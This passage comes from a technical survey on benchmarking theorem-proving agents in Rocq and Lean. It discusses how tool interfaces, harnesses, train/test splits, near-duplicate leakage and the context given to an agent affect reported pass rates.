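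The results of the actual agents support this reading. Graph2Tac, which works with graphs, proved about 26 percent of its 2,000 test theorems, while the language model, which worked with text, proved 15 percent. If the interface had been the main obstacle, we would expect the text-based agent to do better. Blaauwbroek concludes that agents often find a way around the missing tactics, but adds that the agents of the time were probably too weak to find the complex proofs that are hard to represent. The same interface could therefore limit a stronger agent much more, because that agent would find more of these proofs.

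### Whole proofs and code agents

Many language-model provers generate whole proofs instead of predicting single tactics. The model receives the theorem and writes a complete script, which the proof assistant accepts or rejects. With only one attempt, there is no exploration, and the pass rate measures how often the model can write a correct proof without seeing intermediate proof states. If the tester samples many scripts and counts any success, the repetition acts as a crude search, and the score depends on the number of samples, just as a prediction server's score depends on the number of suggestions.

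The code agents of 2026, by contrast, are proving clients that can do more than Tactician's interface allows. They read source files, edit proofs, obtain error messages and revise. Zhou and colleagues found that such agents do very well on CoqStoq even without a search procedure designed for Rocq.

The experiments by Kan and colleagues suggest how much revision contributes. Their prompt contains only the lemma's name, and the agent has to find the statement and the relevant definitions in the files. On the core of Iris, 3,373 of the 4,257 proofs (79.2 percent) passed the first check. The agent repaired the rest after one or more rejections, with about one rejection for every two lemmas overall. With a single attempt per lemma, the agent would have scored roughly 79 percent instead of the 100 percent it reached with feedback.

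Being able to keep the working part of a proof after an error seems to matter more to an agent's success than whether it writes one tactic at a time or a whole script. Afonso and colleagues tested both styles with the language model GPT-6 Sol on their 200 statements from C programs. The agent proved 119 when it added one tactic per edit and 120 when it wrote whole proofs. In both cases it could keep the part of the script that worked and replace the rest. When it wrote whole proofs but had to start from scratch after every error, it proved only 81.

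They also ran AutoRocq, an earlier agent that follows a more rigid procedure, with the same language model, and it proved 94. In more than half of the cases that only the freer agent solved, AutoRocq had attempted the same key steps but got stuck carrying them out. A pass rate doesn't distinguish these failures from ones where the agent never found the key steps.

### Same model, different tools

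A proving client works through its tools, so the tools affect its score. Two studies from 2026 measure this effect by changing the tools while keeping the language model fixed. Neither uses theorems from an existing library, so the size of the effect may be different for proof regeneration.

Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, compared three tool servers for Rocq. The first only compiles a file. The second, Rocq-MCP, is an established server with interactive sessions. The researchers built the third by extending the first. A strong model proposed one new feature at a time, and they mostly kept only the features that helped smaller models on a separate set of problems. They then tested four language models with each server on 244 competition problems, with two runs and a limit of 300 seconds and 200 tool calls per problem.

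| Language model | Compiler only | Rocq-MCP | Evolved server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 80% | 88% |

Every model gained at least 30 points between the first column and the last. With equal tools, Opus was far ahead of Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models, but Haiku with the evolved server did better than Opus with only the compiler. A reader who saw only those last two figures would wrongly conclude that Haiku was the better prover.

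Part of the gain comes from saving time and text. The evolved server keeps a proof session open, so a call to Rocq takes about 1 millisecond, compared with 266 milliseconds for a full compilation. On problems that the models solved with all three servers, they wrote about 6,600 tokens per problem with the compiler alone and 1,600 with the evolved server. A longer time limit might therefore have narrowed the gap.

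Another part comes from proofs that the model does not have to find. The evolved server has a command that tries a series of Rocq's automatic tactics. Viennot and colleagues ran it without any language model, and it solved 52 of the 244 problems, or 21 percent. An agent with this command gets credit for those problems just by running it.

Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *AutoformBench* by taking tools away. Their tasks are Lean statements from advanced textbooks and lecture notes, chosen so that the agent usually has to build missing definitions and lemmas before it can prove the target. They first removed the whole agent loop. On 230 tasks with one proof to fill in, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash received the statement, its context and the textbook proof, and had to answer in a single message. Sol solved 6 tasks and Gemini solved 3. With tools and a budget of up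 to $200 per task, Sol solved 163 and Gemini solved 148.

This first comparison changes many things at once, including the amount of computation, so the researchers also removed individual tools on a fixed panel of 72 tasks while keeping the loop and the budget the same. The REPL runs fragments of Lean code, Loogle searches Mathlib, and the build tool compiles the agent's whole solution.

| Tools available | Tasks solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash |
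|---|---|---|
| Everything (each of three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| Everything except the REPL | 45 | 36 |
| Everything except Loogle | 44 | 35 |
| Everything except the build tool | 39 | 24 |
| Everything except the REPL and the build tool | 4 | 1 |
| Only the tools for reading and editing files | 1 | 1 |

Both models could do without the search tool (Loogle) or the REPL, but without any feedback from Lean they solved almost nothing. Removing one tool at a time understates the importance of feedback, because the agents found substitutes. Sol reconstructed the build through the REPL on 26 of the 72 tasks when it lacked the build tool, and it searched the library's files directly when it lacked Loogle.

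The near-total drop contrasts with the 79 percent of Iris lemmas that Kan and colleagues' agent proved before receiving any feedback. The models and tasks both differ. The Iris lemmas came with their supporting definitions and lemmas in place. In *AutoformBench*, the strongest model's successful solutions had a median length of about 300 lines of Lean, and a single mistake anywhere in a solution would have been enough to get it rejected. On library theorems, feedback probably matters most for long proofs.

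Neither study found that a search tool increased the number of proofs, although the agents used it heavily. Viennot and colleagues saw no gain in accuracy when they added one to their server. But competition problems need few library lemmas, and the agents in *AutoformBench* could search the files without the tool, so these results are weak evidence that search is useless for a library with hundreds of thousands of theorems.

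Better tools can also make proofs cheaper without changing how many are found. On tasks Gemini could solve with or without the REPL, its proofs cost about 1.8 times as much without it. *ShannonProver* (2026), which concerns cryptographic proofs, reports that a more informative display of the proof state mainly made the agent's errors less costly, not less frequent.

Tools that work well for one proof assistant may not suit another. Viennot and colleagues copied their evolved server to Lean and tested it with Sonnet on 60 competition problems. Sonnet solved 33 percent with it, the same as with the compiler alone, and 42 percent with an existing Lean server. They could not rule out that Sonnet's training had included the existing server.

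The harness can even affect whether an agent gives up. Arnal and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes declared a task unsolved after spending a small part of the budget, so they changed the harness to reject these early reports and make the agent continue. Gemini had to continue on 199 of its 341 tasks and went on to solve 41 of them, nearly a quarter of the 179 tasks it solved in all. Claude Opus 4.8 had to continue on 134 tasks and solved none of them.

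### Choosing a setup

Next-tactic accuracy is useful for checking, with little compute, whether a predictor is still learning during training. It is also somewhat informative about a tool like `Suggest`, where a person reads a list of tactics and picks one. For such a tool, the tester should count how often the human tactic appears anywhere in the list. In the 2020 study by Blaauwbroek and colleagues, it was among the first ten suggestions 40.3 percent of the time, more than twice as often as it came first.

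A tester can compare how many proofs two predictors lead to by connecting both to the same search, with the same hardware and the same number of suggestions, and reporting the results per model call and per minute. The pass rate per minute is also the right figure for someone who intends to use `synth`, since they get the search and the model's speed along with the predictions. That rate is a poor measure of a general language model, which could do more with an error message than a fixed search allows.

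Testing whether an agent can prove library theorems in practice requires a proving client with the tools its users would have, and the result applies to the model and tools together. To rank language models, an evaluation should give them all the same tools, and preferably repeat the comparison with different sets, because any one set can favour the model that happens to work well with it. In Viennot and colleagues' test, Sonnet led Opus by seven points with the compiler alone, but the two were level with Rocq-MCP. When Arnal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in their own agent loop and in Claude Code, it solved 211 and 218 of 341 tasks respectively, but 33 tasks were solved in only one of the two runs.

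## Separating test theorems from training theorems

An agent that learns from a library needs human proofs to train on, and the tester must withhold other proofs for the test. The rule that divides the two sets is called the split. A careless split lets information about the test proofs into the training data, so the pass rate partly measures what the agent remembers.

### Five ways to divide a library

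- A random split by theorem assigns each theorem to training or test by chance.
- A split by file keeps all the theorems of a source file on the same side.
- A split by project does the same with whole projects or packages.
- A split by dependency order starts from a list in which every item comes after everything it depends on. The tester trains on the first part of the list and tests on the rest. The items can be theorems, files or packages.
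- A split by unseen premise looks at the premises of each proof, which are the earlier lemmas and definitions it cites. Every test proof must cite at least one premise that no training proof cites.

Yang and Deng split CoqGym by project to measure how well agents generalise across domains. They used 43,844 proofs for training, 13,875 for validation (checking and adjusting an agent during development) and 13,137 for testing. *QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, 2024) used two kinds of split. Its main comparison trained on 97 CoqGym projects and tested on 26 others. Its more detailed experiments used only one project, the C compiler CompCert, with 162 files for training and 13 files, containing 507 theorems, for testing.

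### The five splits on a toy library

The following library has two packages and eight theorems. The package `lists` imports `numbers`. The symbol `++` joins two lists, `[]` is the empty list, and `∘` stands for any associative operation.

| Package and file | Theorem | Statement | Human proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| `numbers`, Add | `add_0` | `n + 0 = n` | Induction on `n` |
| `numbers`, Add | `mul_left` | `(n + 0) * m = n * m` | Rewrite with `add_0` |
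| `numbers`, Add | `mul_right` | `m * (n + 0) = m * n` | Rewrite with `add_0` |
| `numbers`, Laws | `sub_left` | `(n + 0) - m = n - m` | Rewrite with `add_0` |
| `numbers`, Laws | `regroup` | `((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d = a ∘ (b ∘ (c ∘ d))` | Rewrite twice with the associativity of `∘` |
| `lists`, Length | `length_app` | `length (k ++ l) = length k + length l` | Induction on `k` |
| `lists`, Length | `length_nil` | `length (k ++ []) = length k` | Rewrite with `length_app`, simplify, rewrite with `add_0` |
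| `lists`, Append | `regroup_app` | `((j ++ k) ++ l) ++ m = j ++ (k ++ (l ++ m))` | None written: Rocq copies `regroup`, with `++` for `∘` |

Here is one possible outcome of each split. Theorems that are not in the test are in the training set.

| Split | Test theorems | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Random by theorem | `mul_right`, `length_app` | `mul_left` has the same proof as `mul_right`; the proof of `length_nil` cites `length_app` |
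| By file | `sub_left`, `regroup` | `mul_left` has the same proof as `sub_left`; `regroup_app` is a copy of `regroup` |
| By project | `length_app`, `length_nil`, `regroup_app` | `regroup` is the original of `regroup_app` |
| By dependency order | `mul_right`, `sub_left` | `mul_left` has the same proof as both |
| By unseen premise | `length_nil`, `regroup_app` | `regroup` is the original of `regroup_app` |

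A random split can put the theorem `mul_left` in the training set and its neighbour `mul_right` in the test set, so an agent can prove `mul_right` by repeating a proof it has memorised. Splitting by file keeps those two together, but `sub_left` has the same proof and is in another file, so a memorised proof can still solve a test theorem.

The project split works only if the training project doesn't build on the test project. If the tester had trained the agent on `lists` and tested it on `numbers`, the training data would have included `length_nil`, whose proof cites the test theorem `add_0`. Nobody using the agent to develop `numbers` could have had that data, because `lists` builds on `numbers`.

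Dependency order rules this out, but it can still put similar theorems on opposite sides of the split. The list behind the table is `add_0`, `mul_left`, `regroup`, `length_app`, `length_nil`, `regroup_app`, `mul_right`, `sub_left`. No theorem on it depends on a later one, so the order is valid. Yet `mul_left` ends up in training and `mul_right` in the test, which the order allows because neither depends on the other.

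Under the unseen-premise rule, `mul_right` cannot be a test theorem while `mul_left` is in training, since both cite only `add_0`. However, the rule still allows the copied theorem, `regroup_app`, as a test theorem. When Rocq made the copy, it replaced the assumption that `∘` is associative with the fact that `++` is associative. No training proof cites that fact, so `regroup_app` counts as having an unseen premise even though the agent has trained on its proof in another notation.

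A tester can close all these gaps by training on `numbers`, testing on `lists`, and dropping `regroup_app` from the test. The agent will still have learned from `mul_left` to rewrite with `add_0`, which it needs to finish proving `length_nil`. Most people would call this learning, although no sharp line separates a learned technique from a half-memorised proof.

### Where Rocq's near-duplicates come from

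Two features of Rocq produce many near-duplicates. The first is the section. When a section closes, Rocq restates its theorems with the section's hypotheses included. For example, n / 2 < n, proved under the hypothesis 0 < n, becomes "for every n, if 0 < n then n / 2 < n". A dataset extracted from Rocq can contain both versions, and a program could derive either from the other.

The second is the module functor, which lets an author develop a theory once for anything that meets a list of requirements. The toy theorem `regroup` requires only an associative operation. To use the theory for lists, someone instantiates the functor with list concatenation, and Rocq copies all its contents with the concrete operation filled in. As Blaauwbroek points out, functors can duplicate far more than sections, because each instantiation makes another complete copy. The instantiation may be in a different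 project from the original, so even splitting the data by project can leave an original in the training set and its copy in the test set.

Authors write each proof only once in the source files, so most duplicates appear only when software extracts everything Rocq has in memory. Roughly half of the 520,000 definitions (including theorems) in the Tactician dataset derive from others through sections and functors.

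A random split exposes nearly all such theorems. Let p be the share of the library used for training, and suppose a test theorem has k near-duplicates. In a large library, the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is about

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a random split puts 90 percent of the library in training, a test theorem with one near-duplicate has a 90 percent chance of having that copy in training, and a theorem with two has a 99 percent chance of having at least one there. These copies can raise the score substantially. If an agent proves 25 percent of unfamiliar theorems and every theorem whose copy it has trained on, and 40 percent of the test theorems have such a copy, it scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 55 percent.

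Blaauwbroek admits to accidentally creating leaky splits several times and discovering them only much later. The lesson is to avoid fully random splits and choose a split where it is obvious that no training data depends on test data. The dataset also includes a pointer from every derived definition to its original. A tester can use these pointers to keep each family of copies on the same side of the split, or to remove the copies from the test.

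The pointers identify only the copies that Rocq made. People also state the same theorem more than once, and finding those duplicates requires comparing the statements. *ProofEvolve* (2026) does this for Lean Workbook, a large collection of Lean statements, before splitting it. The researchers removed 6,935 statements that were identical except for variable names and another 2,651 that were nearly identical, which cut the collection by 46.6 percent, to 10,968 theorems. The largest group of duplicates had 106 members. They checked again for near-duplicates after the split.

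Comparing statements would miss some leaks in the toy library. For example, `mul_left` and `sub_left` are different theorems with the same proof. Comparing proofs as well would catch this pair, but it would also match unrelated theorems that a single automatic tactic can prove.

### How the Graph2Tac study divided its packages

Blaauwbroek and colleagues combined a project split with dependency order. They arranged the 120 packages in a random topological order, so that every package came after the packages it depends on. They then cut the list to put about 90 percent of the material in the training part, which held 91.3 percent of the theorems and 88.8 percent of the proof states.

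The study's appendix states that no test package depends on a training package. This appears to be backwards, because the design requires that no training package depend on a test package. Read literally, the statement also conflicts with the study's results, which include test theorems whose dependencies all occur in the training data.

This method makes packages near the foundations of the library more likely to end up in training, because a package that many others import has to come before all of them. Packages that nobody imports can come last, so the test is weighted towards specialised work at the edge of the library, where people are most likely to be writing new proofs.

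### Do scores fall with distance from the training data?

For each test theorem, Blaauwbroek and colleagues counted the definitions missing from the training data that its statement and human proof needed, including indirect dependencies such as a new definition used inside another new definition. The best agents proved over 60 percent of the theorems with no new dependencies, compared with about 26 percent of the whole sample. Pass rates generally fell as the number of new dependencies rose, and agents that could not learn during the test fell furthest behind.

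The theorems with no new dependencies come from test packages, but they resemble the test theorems of a random split because everything they depend on appears in the training data. A random split of the same packages would therefore probably have produced much higher scores.

This breakdown doesn't show that unfamiliarity alone caused the fall, because a theorem that needs hundreds of new definitions is probably harder in other ways too. Blaauwbroek and colleagues warn that the number of new dependencies depends on the package, since large developments have more of them and may suit some agents better for unrelated reasons.

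LeanDojo allows a comparison between two splits of the same 98,734 Mathlib theorems, each withholding 2,000 for testing. One split selects test theorems at random, and the other selects theorems whose proofs use at least one premise never used in training. Yang and colleagues were worried about pairs like two neighbouring lemmas on quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. One lemma concerns the conjugate of a̅·b and the other the conjugate of a·b̅. Both have the same one-line proof, which rewrites with the rule for the conjugate of a product and then the rule that conjugating twice changes nothing.

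Their agent, ReProver, is a language model that retrieves possibly useful premises from Mathlib and then suggests a tactic. They trained one copy of it, and one of a version without retrieval, for each split. They also tested GPT-4 without further training and `tidy`, a Lean tactic that follows fixed rules. Each method had ten minutes per theorem.

| Agent | Random split | Unseen-premise split | Share of the score that remains |
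|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% | 51% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% | 26% |
| `tidy` | 23.8% | 5.3% | 22% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that random splits overestimate provers because they reward memorisation. Their table supports this less strongly than it appears to. `tidy` cannot memorise training proofs, yet its score fell by more than three quarters on the second test, a larger proportion than ReProver's. The theorems in that test must therefore be harder in themselves. One likely reason is that the rule for selecting them excludes any theorem whose proof cites no premises, and many of those are easy.

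The results for retrieval alone support the conclusion better. The first ten suggestions from ReProver's trained retriever included 38.4 percent of the premises used in the human proof on the random split and 27.6 percent on the other split. BM25, a standard word-matching method that needs no training, fell only from 17.2 to 15.5 percent. If the two tests differed only in difficulty, we would expect the two methods to fall by more similar proportions. The trained retriever seems to have benefited from similar theorems in its training data.

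A stricter split can even produce a higher score. *DAPS* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for selecting premises on 1,000 randomly chosen Mathlib theorems and on 1,000 theorems from files kept entirely out of training, a split it calls more conservative. The first 16 suggestions from its own method included 66.0 percent of the needed premises on the random split and 78.7 percent on the held-out files. LeanHammer, an older method, rose from 61.1 to 67.3 percent.

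At the same time, only 32.5 percent of the new method's suggestions were correct, instead of 37.6 percent. Both changes would make sense if proofs in the held-out files used fewer premises, because it would be easier to find all of them, but more of the 16 suggestions would be wrong. By contrast, *Learning an Effective Premise Retrieval Model for Efficient Mathematical Formalization* (2025) reports that a random split was relatively easy. Which split is harder depends on the theorems each one happens to select.

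Isolating the effect of the training data requires keeping the test theorems fixed and training the agent twice, once with similar theorems and once without. Two nearest-neighbour agents in the Graph2Tac study come close to this comparison. On the same test theorems, the agent restricted to training packages proved 15.0 percent, while the one that could also consult recent proofs during the test proved 25.8 percent. The two agents also searched their examples differently, but much of the gain came from proofs in the same file, according to further experiments.

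### Tuning on the test library

Test theorems can also influence an agent through its developers. If the developers try several settings on a library and keep the one with the best results, they have fitted the agent to that library. This can happen even with a symbolic tool that has no training set.

CoqHammer, which can call several external provers as backends, may be an example. In the 2020 study by Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers, the nearest-neighbour agent proved more theorems in Rocq's standard library than any single backend, but fewer than the backends combined. On the Graph2Tac test packages, however, Blaauwbroek and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour agent proved 25.8 percent of the theorems and the combined backends 17.4 percent. Vampire alone proved most of the theorems that the other backends proved, so the backends complemented each other less than the earlier results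 had suggested.

Blaauwbroek and colleagues speculate that CoqHammer's developers had tuned its translation of Rocq goals on the standard library and that the translation works less well on more complex packages. They could not repeat the standard-library test because CoqHammer depends on that library. The nearest-neighbour agent had also changed since 2020, and CoqHammer had more software errors than the other agents in the new test.

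Differences between packages could also explain the reversal, even if there was no tuning. On poltac, one of the test packages, CoqHammer's combined backends proved 81.6 percent of the theorems and the nearest-neighbour agent 73.5 percent, so CoqHammer ranked ahead, as it did on the standard library.

Rocq's standard library is a risky place to test because so many researchers use it. Zhang, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2024) chose it for the experiments in *Learning Rules Explaining Interactive Theorem Proving Tactic Prediction* partly because it is a standard dataset for machine learning on Rocq. They add that experts wrote its proofs and have refined them for decades. A method that suits such polished proofs may do worse on an ordinary package.

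The usual protection is a separate validation set, which developers may consult as often as they like. It should differ from the test set as much as the test set differs from the training data. If the validation theorems come from the test projects, developers can still adapt the agent to those projects' style and definitions. For Graph2Tac, Blaauwbroek and colleagues tuned some settings by training on a few of the training packages and validating on others. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) applies the same principle to language models that receive no further training, using 20 development theorems from CoqStoq projects that do not appear in the main test.

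That study also deals with a leak between test theorems. Its prompts include the part of the source file before the theorem, so if two test theorems come from the same file, the prompt for the later one may contain the human proof of the earlier one. The researchers replaced theorems until this no longer happened.

### Choosing a split

A random split is reasonable for some purposes, such as testing an agent that will fill in missing lemmas for a Mathlib maintainer. Similar lemmas will usually be nearby, and the maintainer is happy for the agent to adapt their proofs. Testing that agent only on unfamiliar packages would underestimate its value. Even here, a random split slightly overestimates the agent's performance, because it also trains the agent on theorems that come later in the library and may cite the test theorem. Theorems that Rocq has copied mechanically should also be excluded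 from the test, since nobody needs an agent to prove them.

| Intended use of the agent | Suitable split |
|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a library it has trained on | Random by theorem, after removing mechanical copies |
| Writing a new file in a familiar project | By file, with no training file depending on a test file |
| Starting a new project | By project, with no training project depending on a test project |
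| Applying lemmas that it has not seen in use | By unseen premise |

A similar choice arises in software engineering. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) tests a model that predicts which lines of a program will be removed sooner. The model is scored by concordance, which is 1 if it ranks every pair of lines correctly and 0.5 if it does no better than guessing. It scored 0.83 with a split by file, but about 0.75 when the researchers kept together all the lines that a programmer had added in one change. Lines added together often have the same outcome, and the file split had put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The model scored 0.72 when tested on later data. Its score was lowest with a split by repository, which the researchers treat as a separate measure of how well the model transfers to projects it has never seen.

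A drawback of splitting by project is that the result depends heavily on which projects land in the test set. Blaauwbroek and colleagues say that a different choice of packages would probably have given different pass rates, and that leaving out hott and tlc strongly affected their results. Pass rates can differ widely between packages. With ten minutes per theorem, the nearest-neighbour agent proved 73.5 percent of poltac but 16.9 percent of huffman, which has almost the same number of theorems. This agent needs no training, so prior exposure to one of the packages cannot explain the gap.

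A score on thousands of theorems from a handful of packages therefore predicts performance on the next package less reliably than the number of theorems suggests. Repeating the experiment with several divisions of the packages would show how much the score varies, but each division requires training the agent again, and Graph2Tac's main model took 20 days to train. Reporting the pass rate for each package takes almost no extra work. The same is true of a breakdown by new dependencies, which lets readers look up the theorems closest to their own situation. For agents built on pretrained language models, such a breakdown has to account for the fact that the pretraining data may have included the test packages.

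## What the agent may see during the test

During a test, an agent may have access to anything from the bare statement of a theorem to the whole project on disk. What it can see can change its score greatly. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Gemini 3 Pro on 100 Lean theorems. The model proved 65 when it could read the statements of the earlier lemmas in the same file, and 41 when it could not. To predict how useful an agent will be, a test should give it the material it would have in real use.

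### What a working user would have

| Material in view | Would someone writing the proof have it? | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the statement | They would have much more | Too low |
| The premises of the human proof, already picked out | No, finding them is part of the work | Too high |
| Statements of earlier theorems | Yes | Fair |
| Earlier proofs in the same file | Yes, if a person wrote them | Fair for an assistant, too high for an agent that works alone |
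| The whole repository | Only the files that existed at the time | Too high if later files help, too low if the volume of text gets in the way |
| Later files that use the theorem | No | Too high |

These answers apply to someone proving the theorem for the first time. A maintainer who repairs a proof after a library update also has the later files and the old proof, so an agent meant for repairs should have them in the test.

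The order of a finished file only approximates what its author had available when proving each theorem. Authors often go back and insert a lemma above a theorem because the proof turned out to need it, so an agent tested on that theorem starts with a lemma that the author had to think of.

### Testing in library order

An evaluation can give an agent roughly what a user would have by going through the library in order from the beginning. When the agent attempts theorem k, it may use and learn from only what comes before k. Researchers have tested learning systems this way on the libraries of Mizar and HOL4, two other proof assistants, and on Rocq's standard library.

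TacticToe is an agent for HOL4 that learns from human proofs which tactics suit which proof states. *Learning to Reason with HOL4 tactics* (2018) reports that TacticToe's evaluation ran during the HOL4 build, which constructs the library from its source files. During a build, HOL4 passes each goal and its proof to one of a few functions, such as `prove`. *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search* (2021) describes a hook in these functions that runs TacticToe on the goal at that moment. Later theorems do not exist yet, so the tester does not need to filter them out. HOL(y)Hammer, a hammer for HOL4, has to export the library first, so it ran after the build was complete. The whole library is then in memory, and the tester has to exclude later theorems by some other rule.

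TacticToe proved 66.4 percent of 7,164 theorems in HOL4's standard library with 60 seconds per theorem on one CPU (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2018, *TacticToe*). E, an automatic theorem prover that does not learn from the human tactic proofs, proved 34.5 percent.

Tactician, a plugin for Rocq, follows a similar order. *The Tactician* (Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers, 2020) explains that the plugin records every tactic a user runs, with the proof states before and after it, and removes the record if the user undoes the step. When Rocq compiles the file, the plugin stores the records in the compiled version, and any file that imports it inherits them.

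For their 2020 test on the standard library, Blaauwbroek and colleagues imitated a user who writes the library from scratch. For theorem k of a file, the agent could learn from

the proofs in the files it imports, plus the proofs of theorems 1 to k − 1 in the same file.

They contrast this with the usual practice for hammers, where testers sort all files so that each comes after its dependencies and let the hammer learn from every earlier proof. Suppose that in the toy library of the previous section, the file Append imports Laws but not Length, and Length comes before Append in the sorted list. An agent working on Append could then learn from the proof of `length_app` under the hammer rule but not under Tactician's. Blaauwbroek and colleagues call the hammer rule less faithful because it supplies more training data than the file's imports do. A real user might have Length on disk anyway,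 so the rule is not wildly unrealistic.

With library order, an agent that learns only during the test needs no training set, so every theorem in the library can serve as a test item.

However, these tests assume that a human proof is available for every earlier theorem, even those the agent failed to prove. This is realistic for an assistant, because the user writes the proofs it cannot find. But it gives too much help to an agent meant to develop a library alone, which would have no proof to learn from after a failure.

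The records can also be incomplete. By default, Tactician learns nothing from packages that Rocq compiled without the plugin, including the standard library. If a tester forgets to recompile them, the agent will have fewer records than a user with a full installation would, and its score will be too low.

### Online and offline agents

In the Graph2Tac study, Blaauwbroek and colleagues measured how much agents gain from material they first see during the test. The agents had ten minutes for each theorem.

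| Agent | New material it uses during the test | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, offline | None | 15.0% |
| Nearest neighbour, online | Recent proofs | 25.8% |
| Graph2Tac without its component for new definitions | None | about 17.4% |
| Graph2Tac | New definitions and theorem statements | 26.1% |
| Graph2Tac and online nearest neighbour combined | Both | 33.2% |

Graph2Tac represents each definition by an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. It learns the embeddings of definitions in the training set during training. For a new definition, a separate part of the network computes an embedding from the definition's structure and the embeddings of the concepts it mentions. Graph2Tac also treats theorems as definitions, and represents each by its statement without the proof.

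The version in the third row uses random numbers in place of the embeddings of new definitions. It can still name a new lemma in a tactic, but has no information about what the lemma states. It was also trained without the task of computing embeddings, so the versions being compared differ in training as well as at test time. In another experiment, models that had trained on the task also did worse when given random embeddings at test time. At least part of the gain therefore comes from information available during the test.

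The nearest-neighbour agent can only repeat tactics exactly as they appear in its records, but those records grow with every new proof. For example, most proofs in one file of a test package used the package's own tactic, `make_equiv`. By repeating that tactic, the online nearest-neighbour agent proved a theorem in the file that no other agent proved. Graph2Tac can't learn a new tactic during the test, but it can apply a known tactic to a new lemma or definition. It was the only agent to prove one theorem about a newly defined subgroup, and it found the human proof on its first attempt.

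Because the two agents use different material, they prove many different theorems. The combined figure of 33.2 percent comes from a simulation that counts a theorem as proved if either agent proved it within five minutes, which keeps the total time at ten minutes.

### How much comes from copying nearby proofs

The two nearest-neighbour agents in the table differ in how they search as well as in their access to new proofs. The online agent searches the 1,000 most recent tactics, while the offline agent searches all the available training proofs with a faster, approximate method. To separate these effects, Blaauwbroek and colleagues tested six versions. They plotted the results as curves, so the table gives exact figures only for the two main agents.

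| Proofs the agent may search | All their tactics, approximate search | Only the 1,000 most recent tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Imported files that were in the training data | The offline agent, 15.0% | One of the two weakest |
| All imported files | Somewhat better than the offline agent | One of the two weakest |
| All imported files and the current file | Much better | The online agent, 25.8%, the best |

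Access to the current file made the biggest difference, while access to new proofs in other files helped less. The best version had fewer examples to search than the version beside it in the table, so the gain cannot come from the amount of data. Blaauwbroek and colleagues conclude that much of the online agent's success comes from copying nearby tactics in the same file.

In an example from group theory, three consecutive lemmas state that a group W is cyclic, that it has an odd number of elements, and that it meets a third condition. All three have the same one-line proof, `by case: ctiW`, which splits the hypothesis `ctiW` into these three facts and uses the one it needs. The online nearest-neighbour agent proved the third lemma by repeating the tactic from the lemmas above it. Graph2Tac and the offline agents failed, although one of CoqHammer's tactics succeeded without copying.

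Formal libraries contain many routine lemmas, and an assistant that proves them saves its user time, even if it copies the proofs. In an example from *The Tactician*, a user starts with an empty file and proves by hand that adding an empty list to the end of a list changes nothing. Tactician, having learned from only that proof, then finds a proof that joining lists is associative. A test that hid the first proof would underestimate how useful Tactician is.

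Copying is weak evidence of reasoning. The agent in the group-theory example needs no information about cyclic groups, or even about what `ctiW` contains. It also depends on a person having already proved the neighbouring lemmas. If the tester deleted every proof in the file and left only the statements, the agent would have nothing nearby to copy, and its score would fall even though the theorems were the same. A report on the test should therefore state whether the tester removed the proofs one at a time or all at once.

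Many proofs are partly copied and partly new. For example, Tactician proved a standard-library lemma stating that if a function f reverses order, then max(f(x), f(y)) = f(min(x, y)). It had access to a similar lemma about order-preserving functions. For the first three steps, the search took the top-ranked suggestion each time, probably following the similar lemma's proof. Then it had to depart from that proof and use the sixth-ranked suggestion twice in a row. It finished after twelve steps, and its proof resembled the human one but had some redundant steps.

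A tester can estimate how much of an agent's score comes from copying by running a nearest-neighbour agent on the same theorems as a control. If the agent being tested proves many theorems that the control cannot, it is doing more than repeating nearby tactics.

### Chosen premises and whole repositories

Testers of language models must decide what to put in the prompt. VeriSoftBench contains 500 Lean theorems from 23 software-verification repositories and has two conditions with different prompt contents. In both, the model receives the definitions that precede the theorem in its file, but none of the lemmas there.

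- The curated condition adds the definitions and lemmas from other files that the human proof uses, along with the definitions on which these depend.
- The full-repository condition adds the definitions and theorem statements from every file in the repository.

Neither condition includes the proofs of these lemmas. Xin and colleagues let each general-purpose model write eight proofs per theorem and revise failed ones up to three times, using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialised in Lean proofs, could also write eight proofs per theorem but could not revise them.

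| Model | Curated | Full repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Stronger models have since appeared, and the tested models could not explore the repository as a code agent does, but the comparison between conditions is still informative.

The curated scores overstate what the models could do in practice, because the tester used the human proof to choose the premises. A list of premises can reveal most of a proof. In the toy library, anyone who knows that the proof of `length_nil` uses exactly `length_app` and `add_0` has little left to work out.

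*On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case from the Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem. The proof has to show that 2^s · (m / 2^s), an expression in the goal, equals m. The key step is a general lemma for rearranging products, x · (y · z) = y · (x · z). A search by shared words ranks this lemma low and lemmas about powers of two high, because the goal mentions powers twice. A tester who puts the needed lemma in the prompt removes the hardest part of the search.

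Sun and colleagues' agent finds such lemmas by first writing a plan in ordinary language and then searching for lemmas and proofs that match it. With the same library available, the agent proved 128 of 200 CoqStoq theorems using this method and 118 using word matching. Both results are from before the researchers added a step in which the agent reviews its own tactics.

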